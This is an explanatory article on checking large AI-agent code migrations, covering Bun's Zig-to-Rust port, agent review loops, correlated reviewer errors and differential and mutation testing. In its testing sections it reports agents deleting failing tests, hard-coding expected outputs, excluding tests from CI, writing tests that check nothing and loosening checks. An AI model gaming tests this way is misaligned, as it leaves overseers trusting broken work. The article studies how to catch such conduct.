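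The method costs more for larger programs. The main part of Krieger's port used 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Bun's agents wrote 690 million tokens and read many more. Discarding two full runs of the Bun port, at $165,000 each, would have added $330,000, though a team could spend less by stopping those runs before the last rounds of repairs.

### Reviewing a specification until the agent finds nothing

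Abenhaïm had an agent change a program so that AI requests would keep running after their window closed, and put most of the checking into a specification, a written description of what the new code must do. The change added new behaviour, so it wasn't a wholesale migration, and the old program couldn't serve as an oracle, something that decides whether the output is correct. A team that redesigns a program while migrating it has the same problem with any new behaviour.

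The work went through five phases:

1. The agent discussed the request with Abenhaïm and settled its scope.
2. It wrote a specification covering changes to 110 files, which Abenhaïm skimmed.
3. In 14 separate sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and corrected about 85 problems. The number of files grew to 160. The fourteenth session found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the specification.
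4. It wrote the code in 2 hours and 22 minutes, then spent just under an hour fixing errors from the compiler and tests.
5. In 17 more sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections.

Nobody ran the program until all 31 passes were complete. By then the agent had made about 201 corrections. That count is approximate because Abenhaïm lost the records of five passes and estimated five corrections for each. The whole operation cost $2,430. The finished change touched 189 files, 29 more than the specification listed, even after a pass that found no problems.

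The 17 passes over the code made 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections. Someone who stopped after the fifth pass because it made only two corrections would have missed 62 more. The fifteenth pass made ten, more than any of the six before it. Some corrections may have fixed mistakes that earlier ones introduced, so the numbers don't show how many defects the first draft had.

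Abenhaïm stopped after two consecutive passes with no findings. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct. The passes compared the code with the specification, so code that follows a mistaken specification produces no findings. The same model also did all the checking, so a fresh session may miss what earlier ones missed.

Even if the passes were independent, two clean passes could be luck. If one defect remains and each pass has a 30% chance of finding it, both passes will miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. With three such defects, both passes will find nothing about 12% of the time. Repeating the process until two passes are clean also gives it many opportunities to get that result by chance.

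The case shows that a large change made this way can work in ordinary use. It is also good evidence that one pass isn't enough, because later passes kept finding problems. We can't judge from a single case how often the method succeeds or, without a comparison, how much the 31 passes contributed. The existing unit tests passed, but they didn't cover the new behaviour, and the agent wrote the new tests itself.

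Abenhaïm designed the agent, carried out the change and judged the result, and his company distributes the agent. He published more than 1,500 pages of session logs, and anyone can download the program and try the new feature. But the source code is closed, so outsiders can't search it for defects the agent missed. He suggests that someone independent repeat the method on a public codebase.

### Reserving people for the riskier changes

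Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team leaves routine changes to its agent reviewers and automated checks. Brekelmans says the engineers concentrate on riskier changes, disagreements between reviewers, and changes that could affect the running service. The engineers also write the specifications and set the limits on architecture and security. Agents can propose changes but can't decide what the system allows.

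This makes a day with 1,211 pull requests more manageable. If all nine engineers spent six hours reviewing and gave each change half an hour, they could examine 108 changes, or about 9% of the total. The team would have to select the changes that most need human review.

Disagreement between reviewers is a useful signal because collecting it takes no human effort. But it reveals a bad change only if at least one reviewer or check objects. If a bad change looks safe and every reviewer and check approves it, it won't reach an engineer. To learn how often that happens, the team would have to read some of the changes that nothing had flagged.

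### What a random sample can show

A person who reads a random sample of files can calculate how bad the unread files might still be. Let p be the share of all files that contain a defect. A file chosen at random has no defect with probability 1 − p, so n randomly chosen files all have no defect with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

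n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If more than about 3/n of the files were defective, the chance of drawing a clean sample of n files would be less than 5%.

For 100 files, the limit is 3%, or 43 of Bun's 1,448 files. An exact calculation, which allows for the sample being 7% of the total, gives 41. Someone could therefore read 100 files, find nothing wrong and still have about 40 defective files in the program. The reading times below assume 400 lines an hour and files of average length, about 370 lines of Zig and 700 of Rust.

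| Random files read, all without defects | Defective files still plausible among 1,448 | Time to read the old and new versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 910 | 8 hours |
| 30 | 136 | 80 hours |
| 100 | 41 | 267 hours |
| 300 | 12 | 800 hours |

These limits assume that the reader recognises every defect. A reader who notices only half of them must check twice as many files for the same assurance, so the limit for 100 clean files rises from 3% to about 6%.

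The calculation works for other kinds of trial too. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in roughly thirty sessions. If those sessions were typical of future use, bugs could still appear in as many as one session in ten.

Sampling is poor at finding isolated mistakes. Suppose Bun's 19 known regressions came from defects in 19 different files. A reviewer who read 100 of the 1,448 files, chosen at random, and caught every defect in them would find 1.3 of the 19 on average, and would find none about a quarter of the time. A real reviewer would do worse because, according to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

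Reading a random sample of files reveals little about rare defects, but it is much better at finding mistakes that agents repeat. If agents broke a rule in 10% of files, a random sample of 30 would include at least one violation about 96% of the time. A team that corrects the agents' instructions needs to find these mistakes, and one example is enough to prompt a new rule and a search for other cases. Reading 30 files is therefore a sensible use of two weeks for one person.

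### When to choose by risk

A reader who wants to find as many defects as possible should choose files by risk if the risky files yield more defects per file than files chosen at random. This is true when s > H/N, where N is the number of files, H is the number that look risky, and s is the fraction of all defects that those H files contain.

For example, an approver of the Bun port might pick out the 200 files that handle memory shared with C++, about 14% of the total. If those files contained 10 of the 19 defects, reading 100 of them would find five on average, nearly four times as many as reading 100 files chosen at random from the whole port. If the approver had guessed badly and the 200 files contained only two defects, reading 100 of them would find one on average, slightly fewer than random selection would.

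The potential damage from a defect also matters. An approver might reasonably read all the code that handles passwords before any of the code that colours help text, even if both were equally likely to contain mistakes. Risky code is also easier to find when the rulebook requires agents to mark anything they are unsure about, although an approver shouldn't assume that unmarked code is safe.

The 3/n calculation doesn't apply to the rest of the program when the reviewed files were chosen by risk. Finding no defects in 100 memory-handling files gives little evidence about the printer or the package installer, and finding many doesn't mean that the other files are equally bad. An approver with time for 100 files could review the 70 riskiest and choose 30 at random from the remainder. If those 30 were clean, the defective share of the remainder would probably be below 10%. A defect among them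 would show that choosing by risk had missed a defect.

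## Using AI agents to review the work of other agents

The agents that ported Bun wrote far more code than people could read, but other agents could read all of it. Two of them examined every line of the first translation before anyone ran it. This method is called adversarial review because the reviewers are told to look for reasons the code is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure how many defects these reviewers catch and how often two of them miss the same one.

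### The review loop

Each loop in the Bun port used four agents.

1. An implementer wrote the code, with the Zig original and the porting rules in front of it.
2. Two reviewers examined the change, each in a separate session. They didn't see the implementer's reasoning.
3. A fixer applied the reviewers' suggestions.

The same loop later handled compiler errors, crashes and failed tests. Anthropic recommends that reviewers name the rule behind each finding, and that a third agent settle disagreements between reviewers. It also advises using smaller models for most of the writing and saving the largest for review.

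In Sumner's illustration of the loop, the reviewer sees only the diff, but in the trial on three files, the reviewers also compared the Rust code with the Zig original and the rulebook. A port needs that comparison. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself, so it tends to miss whatever the writer missed. Bun's Zig code provided an outside standard, but a reviewer given only the diff could not use it.

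### A bug the compiler accepted

One bug the reviewers caught was in the code Bun uses to start another program. Bun exchanges data with that program through a pipe and keeps a record of the pipe in memory. To close the pipe, Bun hands the record to a C library called libuv. Libuv keeps the record's address until its next round of work, then calls a function in Bun that frees the memory.

The new Rust code kept the record in a Box, which Rust frees automatically when the surrounding block of code ends. That block ended just after the code handed the record to libuv, so libuv would have gone on using freed memory. Bun's function would then have freed the same memory a second time, when it might already have held other data.

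Either mistake can crash a program or corrupt its data, and Sumner had started the port to get rid of such bugs. The Rust compiler accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does with an address. Zig never frees memory automatically, so the same steps there wouldn't have caused the problem. The fix stopped Rust from freeing the memory automatically, so that only the later function would free it.

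Sumner shows three bugs of this kind and says there were many, but gives no total.

### Keeping the writer's reasoning from the reviewer

Sumner separated the sessions because programmers who want to merge their own code are poor judges of it, and he thinks models have the same bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated the patches' correctness. When a model rated the patches in a new conversation, a correct patch outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time. When it rated the patch in the same reply that produced it, this fell to 89%, mainly because incorrect patches got higher ratings. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so removing the author's name from a change is no substitute for reviewing it in a new session.

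A fresh session helps less with finding particular mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to tell apart from the fresh session, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes little extra effort.

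### How many defects AI reviewers find

In the most recent careful measurement, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels classed 55 as wrong. The models could read the whole repository and run their own tests.

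| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches stopped | Correct patches stopped | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

If one in six patches is wrong before review, about one in eleven of those that Opus accepts at high effort is still wrong. That is a real improvement for twelve cents, but far from enough to replace other checks.

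The results may understate the reviewers' ability, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check a requirement that wasn't in the original task. This is less of an excuse in a migration, where the new program has to reproduce the old one's behaviour even if nobody wrote it down.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on a harder task. The test used 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect, and checked whether the reviewer's comments identified that defect. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would badly overestimate how many defects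 it catches. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found consistently low detection rates for two review tools, even though they followed each change through successive revisions.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues had people review the changes that the agents reviewed, so their figures don't show that agents are worse reviewers than people, who also miss many defects.

False alarms matter more when another agent acts on them. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed and corrected them without running any code. Claude Opus 4.7's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed hidden tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's solutions but broke thirteen, and the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The fixer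 in Bun's loop could in principle reject a bad suggestion, and the compiler and tests later caught some bad repairs.

Company figures cover much larger deployments but are weaker evidence of accuracy. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised agents review a change and a coordinator merges their findings. In 30 days it carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes, at an average cost of $1.19 per review, and produced 159,103 findings. Engineers overrode it on 0.6% of the changes.

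That low figure is easy to misread, since the override exists mainly for urgent fixes and engineers can invoke it before the review starts. They also seldom need it, because the system still approves a change with a single warning. Cloudflare doesn't report what share of real defects the agents find or what share of their findings are false. It does say the agents struggle with timing-dependent bugs, effects on other systems, and the reasons behind a design.

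### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only by catching defects that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of all defects, and their misses are independent, then 4% of defects (20% × 20%) get past both.

Some defects are hard for every reviewer, however. Let r be the correlation between the misses, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that both reviewers always miss the same defects. By the definition of correlation,

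r = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m))

and therefore

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. This means 12% of defects get past both reviewers, three times the 4% that would if their misses were independent. The other rows of this table use miss rates close to those that Shen et al. and Pereira et al. measured for the best reviewers.

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
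|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| 45% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| 67% | 45% | 49% | 54% | 56% | 67% |

Most estimates of r come from tasks other than code review. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 0.21 for ten others. A panel of k judges is worth about

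k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones, so the nine were worth 2.2 and the ten were worth 3.5. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.39, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasting is a poor guide to code review, though, because every sensible forecaster is wrong when an unlikely event happens.

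*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to share more errors, as do more accurate models. The second finding weakens the case that better models will make better pairs of reviewers. The evidence on developers is mixed, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear effect of model family on only some of its data.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records can't show how much different models' reviews overlap in the defects they catch, because the records rarely reveal which model wrote or reviewed a change and don't list its true defects. A later experiment by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, offers a rough estimate, though only a third of its material was code. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64 of the same 150.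 Both models found 35 of the errors and both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31 between their detections.

Human programmers also share blind spots. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Failures overlapped even across different agents and programming languages, and many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

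The rulebook for a port is a similar shared source of error. Bun's reviewers checked that the code followed the porting rules, so a mistaken rule could have led them to approve wrong code or reject correct code. Using a different model as the second reviewer wouldn't help if both reviewers were given the same mistaken rule.

### A fresh session, another model or another kind of check

Repeating a review with the same model adds little when the review gives only a simple verdict. Shen and colleagues reran 20 of Opus's reviews in new sessions, and none of the verdicts changed. Lists of findings vary more between sessions. In Song's experiment, two fresh Claude sessions both found about 52% of the planted errors that either one found, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

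One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Comparisons on a single change are even harder to interpret. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a commit on which two model families each found problems the other missed, but two runs of one model might have differed just as much.

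None of these experiments directly compares a new session, a new model and a different kind of check. The best argument for a different kind of check is that compilers and tests fail for different reasons than models do. The compiler accepted the asynchronous close, which a reviewer caught, but compilers reliably reject type errors that a reviewer may overlook. Agents can also produce such checks. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026), a challenger agent tries to break C-to-Rust translation rules with small programs that anyone can run, and some verification systems require a failing test with every reported bug. A team that already has one capable reviewer in a fresh session should probably work on tests next rather than add another reviewer. If it does add one, it should use a different model that is at least as capable.

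### What a person can check

A person can measure AI reviewers directly by planting faults in code and counting how many the reviewers catch. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing reviewers on known defects before use. Anthropic similarly advises engineers to check that a migration's test suite fails on deliberately broken code.

In a port, the planted faults should resemble translation mistakes, such as a cleanup step that runs twice or a line that Rust drops from release builds. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true detection rate for such faults is probably between 67% and 89%. The test should also include correct code, since a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every fault. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so bugs from the trial run or earlier ports make better test material.

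Disagreements between reviewers are worth reading because they show where a rule is unclear or a reviewer is careless. Agreement, however, can make a review look more complete than it is. Software engineers sometimes estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between two independent reviews, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of defects found in both. For the pair of reviews in Song's experiment, that gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, but there were actually 150. The estimate was too low because the reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

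Someone also has to notice when reviewers accept the implementer's excuses. The reviewer doesn't see the implementer's private reasoning, but it does see the comments in the diff, which can be just as persuasive. Sumner's rule against paragraph-long justifications dealt with the obvious cases, but the temporary number with a much shorter justification still passed review and later caused a regression. A team could give one reviewer the diff without its comments and see whether the verdict changes.

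Very quick approvals are also worth checking. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, some of Opus's low-effort reviews contained no reasoning before the verdict. All of these reviews approved the patch, and a third of those patches were wrong.

Sumner says he reviewed the port partly by checking that the agents caught discrepancies between the Zig and Rust code and enforced the two guides. These checks are good evidence that the loop was working and that the findings he looked at were real. Unlike reading the code afterwards, they also let him correct the reviewers while the work was under way.

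But a list of the reviewers' findings doesn't include the defects they missed. To learn about those, Sumner had to read code himself or plant faults. He read part of the port but reports no test with planted faults. The 19 known regressions got past both the reviewers and the test suite, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from that number without knowing how many defects the first draft contained. The regressions would make a good test for the next team's reviewers, since Bun's repository still holds the code that caused them.

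## Testing the new program against the old one

When programmers add a feature, somebody has to decide what the correct output is before testing it. In a migration, people can find the correct output by running the old program. They give both programs the same input and investigate any difference. They don't have to read the new code to do this, and a computer can make millions of comparisons overnight.

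### The old program as an oracle

Testers call this method differential testing. The classic account is McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). At the computer company DIGITAL, McKeeman generated random C programs and fed each one to several compilers. If one compiler crashed, ran forever or gave a different result from the others, the test had probably exposed a bug. Nobody could have worked out by hand what so many random programs should print, so the other compilers served as the oracle.

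McKeeman also recommends differential testing for replacing an old compiler with a new one, because existing customers will accept the new compiler only if it behaves the same way. The comparison flags every difference from the old compiler, even where the new result is correct. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google use the method to compare two versions of the same program.

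*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, so no tool can always give the right answer. In practice, testers search for differences until they run out of time or ideas.

### The procedure, using the `date` command

In October 2025, version 25.10 of the Linux system Ubuntu replaced many of its basic commands with versions rewritten in Rust. One of them, `date`, is a good small example, although this wasn't an AI port. The command prints the current time, converts dates between formats and, with the option `-r`, shows when a file last changed. A tester could compare the old and new versions of `date` in five steps.

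1. Choose what to compare. For `date`, this is the printed text, any error message, and the exit status that tells other programs whether the command worked. Other programs may also write files or send messages, and their speed may matter.
2. Gather inputs, such as every documented option with dates from different seasons. Settings are inputs too. The first time McKeeman's team tried random compiler settings, one compiler failed on its own header files.
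3. Run both programs under the same conditions, with the same files, time zone and language. Plain `date` prints the current time, so both versions need the same fixed clock.
4. Remove harmless differences. When Ubuntu's developers compared the two versions of `date -r`, they ignored differences in language, such as "Di" for "Tue".
5. Investigate the rest, and decide for each difference which program is wrong.

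Users of early versions of the new `date` reported these differences:

| Input | Old `date` | New `date` |
|---|---|---|
| `-r /usr/bin/bash` | 8 September 2025, when the file last changed | 16 October 2025, the day of the test |
| `-d "2020-06-13 05:00:00" +%s` | 1592017200 | 1592020800 |
| `--date="Tue May 13 09:57:28 UTC 2025"` | the date in local time | "invalid date" |

The first bug did the most damage because its wrong answer looked reasonable. *rust coreutils "date -r file" returns a wrong date* (Rainer-Harbach, 2025) traced a failure of automatic upgrades to it. Ubuntu checked a file's age to see whether an upgrade was due, and the file always seemed brand new. The official notice, *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems* (Klode, 2025), listed desktops, servers and cloud machines among the affected systems. Automatic updates stopped silently for some users, according to *Rust Coreutils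 Bug That Broke Automatic Ubuntu 25.10 Updates Is Now Fixed* (sk). Running `date -r` on an old file once with each version would have exposed the bug.

The second difference, from the bug report *Incorrect seconds value from "date +%s"*, is exactly one hour. The old version treats 05:00 as a local time two hours ahead of universal time, and the new version treats it as one hour ahead, so the new version probably ignored summer time. If so, testing only winter dates would not have revealed the error. The third difference, from *tzdata fails to install when using rust-coreutils* (Klode, 2025), shows up on the first attempt because the new version rejects the input.

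The fourth step can go wrong too. Many programs print the time of each run, so a tester may tell the comparison to ignore all dates. That rule would have hidden the first two bugs. It is safer to run the old program twice on the same input and ignore only what changes between runs.

Investigating differences takes the most human time, so McKeeman automated part of it. Software repeatedly deleted or simplified a piece of the test program and kept the change if the compilers' results still differed. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. One bug also tends to cause many differences, so fixing each bug before investigating more differences saves time.

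### Comparing more than the final output

A comparison can reveal differences only in what the team chose to record. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) illustrates this with two AI-written ports of NetHack, a dungeon game with 442,901 lines of C and Lua. Both are entries in a contest announced in *The Teleport Contest* (Bau, 2026). A port has to draw the same screen as the original after every keystroke. The contest tests each port on 88 recorded games, about 22,000 screens in all, and keeps half of the games secret.

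In one public game, a pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Two contest entries, lockwo and xeophon, both draw the right screens. In the original program, the bite takes away the zombie's last 2 hit points, and the pony's own maximum goes up by one, to 8. The lockwo port does the same, but xeophon has special code for saddled ponies. That code generates the random numbers, because the contest also tracks them, but ignores the results. It then prints the message and deletes the zombie, which still has 2 hit points, without raising the pony's maximum. Bau found this by reading the code, but nobody will read all of xeophon's roughly 130,000 lines.

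Owen Lockwood, who built lockwo, had changed the original game to record hidden facts after every keystroke, such as each monster's position and hit points. The port recorded the same facts. A comparison program found the first difference between the two records and reported the keystroke, both values and the nearby C code, so the agent knew which function to fix. The same comparison would have flagged xeophon as soon as the zombie disappeared.

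In July 2026 xeophon had the higher score overall, but did far worse on the secret games than on the public ones. Lockwood's score dropped much less. We can't tell from two entries how much of this difference came from comparing hidden state, since Lockwood also organised the agent's work around individual C functions. Xeophon's drop shows why a team should keep some test cases away from the agents that write the code.

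Andreas Kling also compared intermediate output when porting part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine. The engine first turns a script into a syntax tree and then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. The Rust version had to produce exactly the same tree and bytecode as the C++ version (Kling 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). A mistake in the tree would therefore show up even if no later stage depended on it yet.

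Comparing internal data works best when the port keeps the old program's structure. If a team redesigns the program, as Krieger did, much of the old internal data has no counterpart in the new one, so the team can compare only the two programs' external behavior.

### Where the inputs come from

The easiest inputs to use are those in existing tests, which cover what developers thought worth checking. But tests in the old language often call internal functions that won't exist in the new program. Anthropic advises separating these tests from those that use the program from outside, then rewriting the outside tests to run against both versions. Agents can do the rewriting, as long as a reviewer checks that they haven't made the tests less strict.

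Recordings of real use include inputs that developers would not think to test, such as an unusual date format in one customer's scripts. They are weaker on rare events. A recording made in March, for example, contains no end-of-year accounts. Replaying a request also requires the database to be in the same state as when the user sent it. Kling used live input instead, browsing the web with both versions of the engine running and comparing their output on every script. Teams can make the same comparison on their users' live traffic, which is called a shadow run.

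Random inputs reach cases that neither developers nor users have tried, but most random input is useless. A compiler rejects a random string of characters almost immediately, so McKeeman's team built generators at seven levels of quality, from random characters up to programs that resembled real ones. Even simple inputs exposed bugs. One compiler rejected a number with too many leading zeros, and another crashed on the constant 1E1000.

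Random testing can easily miss a difference that affects very few inputs. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. JavaScript's standard rounding function gives 3. A careless port from Python to TypeScript would agree with the original on 2.4, 2.6 and 3.5, but not on 2.5. If the inputs have six random digits after the decimal point, one in a million is an exact half, and the languages disagree on half of those. A million random inputs would miss the difference about 61% of the time, whereas a tester who knew both languages would try 2.5 first.

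For small functions, a tool can cover every input. A function that takes one 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. With two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. Formal tools instead turn both functions into logical formulas and use a solver to search for an input that gives different results. If the solver proves that there isn't one, the functions give the same result for every input.

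These tools struggle with large programs, partly because loops and shared memory make the formulas enormous. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that VERT, an earlier C-to-Rust project that combines translation with verification, used 534 programs with a median length of about 100 lines in its experiments. A team could still apply such a tool to the functions where a mistake would be most expensive, such as those that calculate interest. Someone should check what the tool proved, because Luu, writing about agents and testing, found that agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties.

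### Bun's test suite

Bun's TypeScript tests ran unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner gives the size of the suite on three of the six platforms. An assertion is a single check, such as whether a function returned 4.

| Platform | Assertions run | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

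The first column counts how many times assertions ran, so one assertion in a loop can add thousands to the total. The number of tests is a better guide to how much behaviour the suite covers, and 60,000 tests is still a lot.

At first, 972 test files failed in CI, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later, 23 failed, and a day and a half after that, every test passed on Linux. Windows took the longest. Some demanding tests opened as many network connections as the machine allowed, started about 10,000 processes or checked for memory leaks.

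Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted no tests, and he checked himself that the tests were running. This is worth checking in any migration, and counting the tests before and after takes only a minute. In *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, Nam reports that agents porting the TypeScript library typia to Go deleted failing tests, hard-coded the expected outputs and excluded tests from CI. When Farrukh and colleagues gave an agent a whole C program to translate without further guidance, the result compiled and passed its tests but covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the original test cases.

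Some tests failed even though the port wasn't wrong. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error. The Rust version uses less memory for each level of nesting, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

Bun's suite checks the new program against expected results in the test files, not against the old program's output, so it isn't differential testing in the strict sense and can't reveal a change in behaviour that no test checks. Sumner's account includes benchmarks of both versions, but no systematic comparison of their outputs on inputs from outside the suite. According to Willison (2026), Bun 1.4 later added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, an older JavaScript runtime. Such tests are especially useful because other people wrote them for another program.

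### Migrating a program with few tests

Krieger had no such suite for the Python program. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on the old and new versions and compared the results. Krieger treated any change in behaviour as a bug. A separate agent worked on fixing each failing scenario, and the process repeated until the two versions matched on all seven.

Seven scenarios are very few. Even if they had been a random sample of everything people do with the program, about a third of that use could still have gone wrong. Krieger therefore had Claude design a larger test suite, then run it and fix what failed, four nights in a row. Anthropic says the tests found small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have predicted, but doesn't say how many.

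Mindstone, a small software company, did this on a larger scale. Its paper *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes how agents combined 86 Go services, about 500,000 lines in total, into one TypeScript program. The Go code had no tests, so agents wrote about 7,500. Each test sent a request to a service and checked the response, the database changes and any messages to other services. The same tests then ran against the TypeScript version, with the same database and messaging software.

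When the team found a difference, they wrote a test that passed in Go and failed in TypeScript, then looked for the same mistake elsewhere. One search uncovered a class of errors in how the new program named the fields in its messages. Mindstone reports no regressions when it switched over, but this is the company's own account and can include only problems that somebody noticed.

### Copying old bugs on purpose

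Mindstone's first rule was to change nothing, so the TypeScript code had to reproduce any bug in the Go code. This makes the comparison much easier to use, because every difference that isn't harmless is a mistake, and a script can report it without a person's judgement. If agents were allowed to improve the program as they translated it, someone would have to decide whether each difference was an improvement or a mistake. Kling's Rust code even copies the way the C++ version assigns temporary storage, since the bytecode would otherwise differ.

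Users may also depend on the old behaviour. The old `date` accepted options after the output format, but the new one didn't. In *date: gnu date allows options after format*, Hasenack (2026) asked whether to change the new `date` or the programs that relied on the old order, including the debugging tool strace. The new version's developers decided to accept both orders. Other differences remained in Ubuntu 26.04. A user in the forum thread *Date command behaviour different between 24.04 and 26.04* describes having to change scripts because of one.

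Nobody should deliberately copy a security hole, and some bugs are hard to reproduce in the new language. For example, Rust's automatic clean-up removed several of Bun's memory leaks. A team can allow such exceptions and still keep the comparison useful if it lists each one with a reason and treats any other difference as a mistake. The remaining old bugs can wait until after the migration, when fixing each one is a small change that a colleague can read.

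### Testing the tests

A test suite should pass on the original program and fail on deliberately broken code. Mutation testing is a systematic way to break the code. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests. It repeats this with many different changes, called mutants. Then

mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

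where an equivalent mutant is one that doesn't change what the program does, so no test could catch it.

Before the port begins, the team can check the tests by deliberately breaking the old program. If someone deletes a line of the old code and every test still passes, the tests could also pass if an agent left that line out of the new program. The team should add a test for that line while they can still run the old program to get the correct output.

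Running a large suite once for every mutant takes a lot of computer time, but a random sample of mutants is enough to estimate the score. A reviewer can do a rough version of this test by hand. In *No safeguards?*, a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, marcH (2025) suggests pointing at a couple of lines in a programmer's change and asking whether any test fails when the programmer breaks them.

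Many teams instead measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Coverage is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the tests would catch a fault. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and used mutation testing to measure how many faults each suite caught. Suites with more coverage caught more faults, but mainly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate.

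Coverage is still good for finding code that no test reaches. Seirdy, discussing that study in *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness*, also recommends it for finding code that can never run. A team could delete such code before a migration instead of porting it.

Coverage is an even worse guide when agents are trying to raise it. Mindstone at first told its agents to increase coverage, and they did, but many of the tests ran code without checking anything. For example, if a service was supposed to look up a user, the test supplied a fake reply and never checked that the lookup had happened. Mutation testing would have exposed these tests, because they would still have passed with the lookup removed.

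Mindstone deleted the whole test suite and had the agents start again with stricter software, which recorded every response, database change and outgoing message, and failed any test that left one unchecked. Agents then began to mark values as free to vary, which is legitimate for a value such as a timestamp. The team ran the tests twice and compared the recordings. In one service, 57 of the 108 values marked this way were identical both times, so the tests should have been checking them.

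### Andrew Kelley's objection

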